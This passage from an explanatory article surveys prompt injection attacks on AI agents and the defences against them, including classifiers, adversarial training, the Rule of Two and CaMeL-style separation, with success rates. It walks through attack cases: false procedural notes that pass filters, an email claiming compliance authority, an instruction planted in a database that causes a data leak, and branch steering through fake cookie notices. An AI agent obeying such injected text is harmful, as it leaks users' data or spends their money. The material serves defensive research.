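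They also tested commercial models, which have their own defences. Injections succeeded against GPT-5 in 0.2% of AgentDojo cases but in 52.6% of cases on SEP, a benchmark of text tasks that don't involve an agent. For Gemini 3 Pro, the rates were 2.3% and 74.6%. In both benchmarks, the injected text reached the model as a tool's output. This pattern would be expected if the models had memorised typical attacks on agents rather than learned to disregard instructions from tools. It could also mean that the models are less likely to refuse injected requests that seem harmless.

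Meta-SecAlign assumes that the agent's software already knows which text to trust. The researchers say their method offers no protection when the model itself must decide whether to follow a document, as with the README file.

### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting is meant to show a model where text came from without retraining the model. *AgentSys* describes it as marking untrusted text with delimiters or an encoding, while the version that Nasr and colleagues tested marks the trusted text. A related method, DefensiveTokens, adds a few specially chosen tokens to the start of the input to direct the model's attention to the user's request.

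These methods require few resources, and a developer can use spotlighting without being able to retrain the model. But the marks it adds to untrusted text are also input that the model has to interpret. Ye and colleagues found that a model could misidentify text written like a user's request as user text, even inside tool tags, and there is no obvious reason a different mark would always prevent this.

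### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported breaking 12 published defences, most of which had originally shown attack success rates near zero. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The table shows the results for defences against prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
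|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore the data slot | Every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains a preference for the legitimate answer | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

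Meta-SecAlign's rate on AgentDojo's fixed attacks had been 2%. The defences can't be ranked by these rates, because the researchers tested them on different benchmarks and picked whichever attack seemed most promising for each defence. They also gave their attacker more information than most real attackers have, such as a classifier's confidence score after every attempt.

Many of the texts that got past the classifiers looked like ordinary workplace notes about procedure. They resemble the lamp seller's false report about an employer's purchasing policy. A classifier strict enough to block them would also block many genuine notes.

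More than 500 people also attacked the defences in an online contest, and together they did better than automated search. On a subset of the scenarios, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

Nasr and colleagues see the same pattern as in earlier research on image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks failed against new ones. Adversarial training worked better. It searches for attacks on the current version of the model throughout training and trains the model on them, though it protects only against the kinds of attack it searches for. SecAlign's designers considered searching during training but found it too slow, since a GCG search can take over 30 minutes for each example. OpenAI's GPT-Red, which trains against models that are learning to resist it, comes closer to adversarial training.

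### Why deployed systems report low rates

The companies that run agents report much better results. Anthropic plants injections in simulated web content during training and rewards Claude for recognising them and refusing to comply. In its browser extension, classifiers also scan all untrusted content entering the model's context for commands in hidden text, altered images and deceptive buttons. When they detect one, the extension steers the model's behaviour. The table shows how often an adaptive attacker succeeded in late 2025.

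| Model | Model alone | Original safeguards | New safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The new safeguards made more difference than the choice of model. The older Sonnet 4 was safer with them than Opus 4.5 was without them. On Opus 4.5, the new safeguards reduced successful attacks by over 80%, compared with only about 5% for the original ones. In later results, no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with Anthropic's auto mode.

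These figures don't contradict Nasr and colleagues' results, partly because the two tests count success differently. Anthropic reports the share of individual attacks that worked, with 100 attempts in each environment. Nasr and colleagues tested whether an extensive search could eventually find one that worked. At a 1.4% success rate, at least one of 100 independent attempts would succeed about 76% of the time. The real chance is probably lower, since successes tend to cluster in the easier scenarios. Even so, a persistent attacker could succeed in many scenarios against a product that stops nearly 99% of attacks.

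The attackers also differed. Anthropic's attacker combined techniques it already knew to be effective, whereas Nasr and colleagues designed attacks around each defence and had ample computing power. A defence can be useful against the first kind of attacker and still fail against the second. Most injections on the live web are crude, so a classifier that blocks only crude ones would still stop most of those an agent encounters. Nasr and colleagues themselves recommend classifiers as one limited layer of protection.

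The systems also differed, as most of the 12 defences were research prototypes tested one at a time, while Anthropic combined a trained model with several safeguards. Combining safeguards helps less than their individual success rates suggest if one text can defeat them all, and Nasr and colleagues' attacks still worked against several filters combined. Settling how strong the newest products are would require tests by outside attackers who know how the safeguards work and have a similar search budget. Anthropic described even a 1% attack success rate as a meaningful risk.

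### Why most of a filter's alarms are false

Filters also make mistakes on harmless text, and these matter more when attacks are rare. Suppose that 1 page in 100,000 is hostile, and a filter flags 99% of hostile pages and 0.1% of harmless ones. Among 10 million pages, 100 are hostile and the filter catches 99 of them. It also flags about 10,000 of the harmless pages. The probability that a flagged page is hostile is

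$$P(\text{hostile} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{99}{99 + 10{,}000} \approx 1\%$$

Only about one alarm in 100 is real, even though the filter classifies 99.9% of pages correctly. The assumed share of hostile pages is realistic, since the search of Common Crawl found an injection on about 1 page in 124,000, and many of those injections did little harm. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000.

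Whether this is tolerable depends on what the agent does after an alarm. If it only asks for confirmation before sending private data, 100 false alarms for each real one may be acceptable. If it abandons the task, users lose 100 legitimate tasks for every attack stopped. If it shows a warning each time, users will probably learn to ignore the warnings.

A second check on the flagged pages can reduce false alarms. If it kept the flag on 99% of the hostile pages and 1% of the harmless ones, about 98 hostile and 100 harmless pages would remain, so about half of the alarms would be real. This assumes that the second check's errors are independent of the first's, but two classifiers trained on similar examples might well misclassify the same pages.

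In *AgentSentry*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that checking content isn't enough, because the same action can be legitimate or hostile depending on why the agent proposes it. An agent might send an email because the user asked or because a document told it to. When a tool returns text, their system therefore reruns the model's next step with the same user request but with any commands removed from the text. It doesn't carry out actions proposed in the rerun. If the model no longer proposes the original action, that action probably depended on the commands. The system then removes the commands, keeps the useful facts and lets the agent continue.

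No attack succeeded against this system in its main tests on AgentDojo, but it raised false alarms on 2.06% to 5.15% of harmless tasks, depending on the model. AgentDojo has only 97 harmless tasks, so those rates correspond to two and five false alarms. That is too few tasks to show whether a filter meets the 0.1% rate in the example. A filter that wrongly flagged 2% of pages would produce about 2,000 false alarms for each real one.

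The 99% detection rate can also fall, because attackers can keep rewriting a hostile page until the filter misses it. The filter's error rate on harmless pages stays roughly constant. PIShield, a classifier that inspects a model's hidden states, detected failed attacks on Qwen3.6-35B much better than successful ones. A high detection rate over all attacks can therefore exaggerate how much harm a filter prevents.

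### Training models to judge an argument

None of these methods deals with a false claim that contains no instruction. A filter that looks for commands won't find one in a lamp seller's invented test result, and a model trained on the instruction hierarchy is still allowed to use the result as information. To handle such claims, a model has to learn when to revise its beliefs.

In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal tried to teach this with debates about trivia questions. At each turn, a model wrote several alternative replies, some stubborn and some receptive, so the conversation branched. A reply earned a point if its answer was right, plus the points earned by the replies that followed from it. They then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring of two alternatives, using the same kind of objective as SecAlign. In the balanced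 version, the better reply resisted persuasion in half the examples and accepted it in the other half. The table shows how Llama-3.1-70B did on new examples.

| Training | Kept a right answer | Accepted a right correction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| To accept only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| To resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

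Balanced training improved both abilities. Training this model only to resist didn't even help it keep right answers, perhaps because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer questions. In another test, after a user expressed doubt and asked whether the model was sure, the untrained model's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1%. The balanced model's accuracy stayed at about 73%, so it became more resistant without losing accuracy on those questions.

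Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also found that they could predict with 95.9% accuracy whether a smaller balanced model would switch answers, using only the probabilities it gave to its own answer and the alternative. Including the speaker's apparent confidence barely improved the predictions. The model had learned to pick whichever answer seemed more plausible given its training, which works well for trivia. This would help much less with a seller's claim about a new lamp's lifetime, because the model has little knowledge to check the figure against.

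This approach also ignores how reliable the adviser is. The balanced 70B model yielded in about 20% of cases where the adviser was wrong and resisted in about 31% of cases where the adviser was right. If the adviser is right in half of their disagreements, the model is wrong about 25% of the time, compared with 50% for a model that always or never yields. But if the adviser is right in 90% of disagreements and these error rates stay the same, the model is wrong about 30% of the time, three times as often as one that always yields.

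Schuster and colleagues' fine-tuning against repetition covers one part of judging sources. A fuller version of such training could present the same claim from sources with different records of accuracy and score the probability $p$ that the model gives to it. Suppose the score is $\ln p$ if the claim is true and $\ln(1-p)$ if it is false. For a source whose claims are true 80% of the time, the average score is

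$$0.8 \ln p + 0.2 \ln (1-p)$$

This is highest at $p = 0.8$, so the model would do best by trusting the source exactly as much as its record justifies. Training this way would penalise excessive doubt as well as excessive trust, unlike training that only rewards resistance.

Such training would still depend on knowing who wrote the text. A model trained to trust civil registries could become easier to deceive with a page falsely labeled as coming from one. The training would be safer if the product's software verified the source and supplied its name separately, so that the page's author couldn't choose it.

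## Can a system be built so that a misled model does little harm?

Training and filters make a model harder to mislead, but a persistent attacker can still succeed sometimes. A designer can allow for this by limiting what the agent can do, whatever it believes. If a payment system refuses any charge over $50, a seller who completely deceives a purchasing agent still gets no more than $50 per sale.

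OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) recommends designing systems to limit the harm a misled model can do, not just block attacks. The company says the most effective attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the tricks con artists use on people, rather than blunt commands. To stop these attacks, a filter would have to detect lies, often without the necessary context.

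In OpenAI's example, an email about a company restructuring listed some ordinary tasks and claimed that the reader's assistant had authority to submit an employee's details to a compliance system. The attack worked on ChatGPT in 50% of tests. The tests used only one email, which outside researchers reported in 2025, and one user request, so 50% is not a general success rate for attacks on ChatGPT. The user also told ChatGPT to check every source that might have information about a new employee process, which invited it to rely on the email.

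OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker, so the employer also uses software that caps refunds and flags likely phishing emails. The worker's judgement still matters, but one mistake can't cost the company very much.

### Sources and sinks

OpenAI uses source–sink analysis to find where limits are needed. An attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. For the purchasing agent, a seller's page is a source and the payment form is a sink. In EchoLeak, the sink was a web address that the employee's software loaded automatically.

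OpenAI guards against one kind of harm, data leaks, with a control called Safe Url. It is meant to detect when ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. It then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way. OpenAI uses the same mechanism in its Atlas browser and its Deep Research tool.

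Requiring a login does not limit an agent enough. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without determining which actions it is allowed to take there. For example, a shop account that lets an agent buy a lamp may also let it change the delivery address.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) tested such limits on AgentDojo with Claude Haiku 4.5, assuming that the attacker already controlled the model's choices. Limiting the agent's actions cut the success rate of destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0%. For attacks that manipulated data, such as a scheduled payment, the rate fell from 90.5% to 12.1%. Of the eighteen attacks that still succeeded, four deleted files, apparently because the rules didn't cover reading a file and then deleting it. Such limits don't depend on how persuasive a text is, but they stop only the harms that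 someone thought to rule out.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identifies three capabilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can trick an agent that has all three into sending out the private data. A designer can check for this combination by listing the agent's tools. Even loading an image counts as external communication, because the image's web address can contain stolen text. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found this kind of flaw. The vendors mostly fixed these flaws by closing the channel through which the data left.

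The trifecta covers only the theft of data, as Willison (2025) acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers*. An agent with no private data could still delete files or buy the wrong lamp. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) therefore broadens the third property to include changing anything outside the agent. Until developers can reliably detect injections, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

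- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three requires supervision, such as a person's approval. The purchasing agent needs all three, since it reads sellers' pages, has the user's card details and places orders. Meta's closest example is a travel assistant that asks the user to confirm every reservation or payment and visits only web addresses from trusted sources.

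The rule can be too strict because it depends only on how many of the properties an agent has, regardless of how much is at stake. An agent that reorders printer paper with a $5 spending limit would need supervision, even though it could do little damage. Meta acknowledges that the rule fits some uses poorly, such as background processes that a request for approval would disrupt.

The rule can also be too loose. Willison first welcomed it, then added a note to *New prompt injection papers* objecting that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change state as safe. An agent with only those two properties could still do harm, for instance by vandalising a public document. Meta also says that the rule doesn't protect against misinformation in an agent's answers. An agent could follow the rule and still tell the user that the worst lamp is the best.

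### Separating the planner from the reader

A designer can also divide the work so that the model that chooses actions never reads untrusted text. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed using two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools. The quarantined model reads emails and web pages but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between them.

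Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email and store it as VAR1. It then tells the controller to have the quarantined model summarize VAR1, and to store the summary as VAR2. Finally, it tells the controller to display VAR2. The privileged model receives only the variable names, not the text of the email or the summary, so an instruction in the email can't reach the model that has the tools.

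This design protects the sequence of actions but not the values used in them. Researchers at Google DeepMind gave the example of a request to send Bob a document, where the meeting notes contain both the document's name and Bob's address. The quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address. An attacker who can write in the notes can make it return a different address, and the system will then follow the planned steps exactly and send the document to the attacker.

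The same researchers, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), designed CaMeL to close this gap. Willison (2025) explains how it works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. The privileged model writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, using only the user's request. An interpreter runs the program and attaches labels, called capabilities, that record where each value came from and who may read it. If the program extracts an address from an email, the address inherits the email's labels. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy, which might allow an email to a known address but require the user's approval for any other. Tracking values this way is called information-flow control.

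### A purchase under CaMeL

Suppose the user asks the agent to buy a good office lamp for at most $50 and send it home. The privileged model might write a plan like this:

```
listings = search_shop("office lamp")
lamp = ask_reader("Which lamp is best?", listings)
buy(lamp, ship_to=home_address, max_price=50)
```

The interpreter runs the search and labels the results as coming from the shop. The quarantined model reads the listings and reviews and returns a product number, which gets the same label. Before the purchase, the policy checks that the delivery address came from the user and that the price is within the limit. The policy has to accept a product number from the shop, because the user didn't give one.

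The table shows what a hostile seller could achieve by writing different things on a product page.

| Text on the seller's page | Ordinary agent, if misled | CaMeL, if its reader is misled |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to email the user's files | Sends the files | Nothing, because the plan has no such step |
| A different delivery address | Sends the lamp there | Nothing, because the address must come from the user |
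| An instruction to choose this lamp | Buys this lamp | Buys this lamp |
| A false review praising this lamp | Buys this lamp | Buys this lamp |

*CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes the remaining risk: an injection that reaches the quarantined model can only change the value stored in a variable. In this plan, the variable `lamp` holds the one decision the user delegated.

### What separation costs

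The main drawback is that the system is less flexible. A planner that can't read web pages can't revise its plan based on their contents. It also can't follow instructions in a document, even when the user wants it to.

CaMeL's results vary with the test. *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival system, ran CaMeL's released code on AgentDojo through an adapter. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The adapter may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage, and in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) describe its loss of performance on AgentDojo as comparatively modest. In *ROPE*, Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found that CaMeL completed no tasks on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks often require a change of plan. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL also used 2.82 times as many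 input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent for the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o.

*AgentSys* is less rigid than CaMeL because its main agent can plan as it goes. A separate worker reads each tool's output, and only values that fit a set format, such as a number in a price field, return to the main agent. On AgentDojo, 0.78% of attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 64.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 63.5% for an undefended agent. With isolation but no further checks, 2.19% of attacks succeeded.

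### Where the labels can fail

A system that tracks untrusted information also has to track how that information affects which steps a program takes. Suppose the plan is to buy lamp A if the reviews mention a fault and lamp B otherwise. Both lamp names come from the plan and contain no untrusted text, but which lamp the agent buys depends on the reviews. Security researchers call this an implicit flow. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that CaMeL can miss a label when a program skips a branch, because its interpreter labels only what it executes.

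*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that add false data instead of commands. The attacks use fake field markers to make an outsider's text look like part of a trusted record.

| Configuration | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Undefended agent | 49.1% |
| CaMeL without policies | 25.0% |
| CaMeL with normal policies | 23.1% |
| CaMeL with strict tracking of implicit flows | 0% |

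Normal policies helped little, partly because the software lost the label when the quarantined model extracted a value. Strict tracking stopped every attack, but the researchers warn that complete policies are much harder to write for real products.

Labels can also disappear when one agent calls another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. Someone had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The coordinating agent never acted on the instruction, but put the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

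The researchers solve this by sending instructions and data through separate channels, so that the second agent's planner sees only the instructions. On their benchmark, the attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with separate channels. The last two rates are nearly the same, even though the planted instruction shows that only the design with separate channels keeps the guarantee.

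### Agents that use a screen

Planning in advance is harder for an agent that operates a computer through its screen, because what will appear is unknown when the plan is written. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner writes a program with branches for every situation it predicts, such as a cookie notice or a failed login. These plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four for AgentDojo tasks. The resulting agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

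Branches in a plan give an attacker a new way to influence the agent. An advertiser can draw a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the reader model may report it as real. The agent then follows its planned steps for closing a cookie notice and clicks on the advertisement. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. It makes the agent take a step the attacker prefers without adding any step to the plan.

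*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) found that branch steering attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5% against one with separate planner and reader models. The paper's system, COBRA, limits which sites and tools the agent may use in each branch and what it may send. It checks outgoing web requests rather than clicks, because the same click could open a tab or confirm a bank transfer. With COBRA, no attack succeeded, and the agent completed 97% as many ordinary tasks as the agent with separate models.

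The finding of zero successful attacks depends on how success is defined. Zingrillo and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the harmful action broke the limits in force at that moment. A false review that makes the agent buy a bad lamp from a permitted shop at a permitted price breaks none of those limits, so it would not count.

### Why the wrong lamp is still allowed

Let $q$ be the user's request, $v$ the information that the reader model extracts from untrusted text, and $A_q$ the set of actions that the plan and its policies allow. If the system works as intended, the agent's action $a$ satisfies

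$$a(q, v) \in A_q \quad \text{for every } v$$

This holds no matter how false $v$ is, but $a$ may not be the best action in the set. If $A_q$ contained only one lamp, no page could affect the purchase, but the agent would have nothing to decide. With eight lamps, a successful deception can lead the agent to buy the worst one at the highest permitted price.

Shortening the quarantined model's answers doesn't stop untrusted content from influencing a purchase. Willison's pattern lets that model send the privileged model a choice from a fixed list, because such a choice has no room for an instruction. A choice among eight lamps contains only three bits of information, which is far too little for a command to email someone's files but enough to determine which lamp the system buys.

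Labels also don't solve the problem, because they record only where a value came from, not whether it is true. For example, the best lamp's product number has the same label as the worst one's, so a system can't use the label to tell which lamp is better.

Ma and colleagues' system, ROPE, shows this limit in practice. Before an action, it checks where each sensitive value came from, rather than fixing a plan. Depending on the task, it accepts values from the user's request, from an authenticated source that the user named, or from the user's own protected records. On AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, 0.3% of attacks succeeded against ROPE. The agent completed 36.7% of ordinary tasks with ROPE and 46.7% without a defence.

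ROPE treats the product in a purchase as a sensitive value. If a user asks for the same lamp as last time, ROPE can check the product number against the order history. If the user asks for a good lamp, the number may appear only on a web page, which ROPE accepts as a source only if it can trace the page to an authenticated source. Otherwise, the system must either refuse the purchase or exempt the product from the check. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that an injection can still steer the agent among values their system accepts. Their tests provide little evidence about choices left to the agent, since 16 of the 20 shopping tasks specified the action and every value it needed.

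### Limiting the cost of a false belief

A designer can keep some sellers' claims out of the decision. The plan could fetch durability results from a testing laboratory's own site and have ordinary code pick the longest-lasting lamp under $50. No review could then affect the choice, but the agent would also miss honest warnings from customers. This works only if the laboratory has tested the lamps and doesn't profit from their sale.

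Spending caps limit how much an agent can lose, whatever it believes. A cap on each purchase isn't enough, because a dishonest seller can charge small amounts many times. The fake documentation site that Zscaler found asked for only $3. A cap on total monthly spending would limit repeated losses too.

Returns reduce the cost of a mistake. In the lamp market where 30 of every 100 lamps are good, an agent that believes every seller and buys every lamp has an average payoff of

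$$0.3 - 0.7L$$

where $L$ is the loss from a bad lamp and a good one is worth 1. If returning a bad lamp recovers half of the loss, $L$ falls from 1 to 0.5, and the payoff rises from −0.40 to −0.05. An agent that reasons perfectly gains nothing from the returns policy if the seller can commit to a signalling scheme. With less to lose, it will buy on weaker evidence, so the seller can praise 6/7 of the bad lamps instead of 3/7, and the agent's average payoff stays at 0. Returns therefore help a misled agent most. They don't help at all if the user discovers the fault after the return period ends, as could easily happen with a false claim that a lamp lasts ten years.

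User confirmation depends on people paying attention. In 2023, Willison predicted "dialog fatigue", in which users who see too many requests learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. CaMeL's designers acknowledge the same risk, and Meta says its rule can fail when, for example, a user blindly confirms a warning. These warnings rest on reasoning rather than measurement. Researchers could test them by mixing a few harmful requests into a long series of ordinary ones and recording how often users approve the harmful ones as the series goes on.

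An attentive user may also lack the information to spot a mistake. A request to send private files to a stranger immediately looks wrong, but a request to buy a well-reviewed lamp for $40 looks like what the user asked for, even if the reviews are false. The user would be more likely to notice the mistake if the confirmation also stated the main reason for the choice and its source, such as "lasts ten years, according to the seller".
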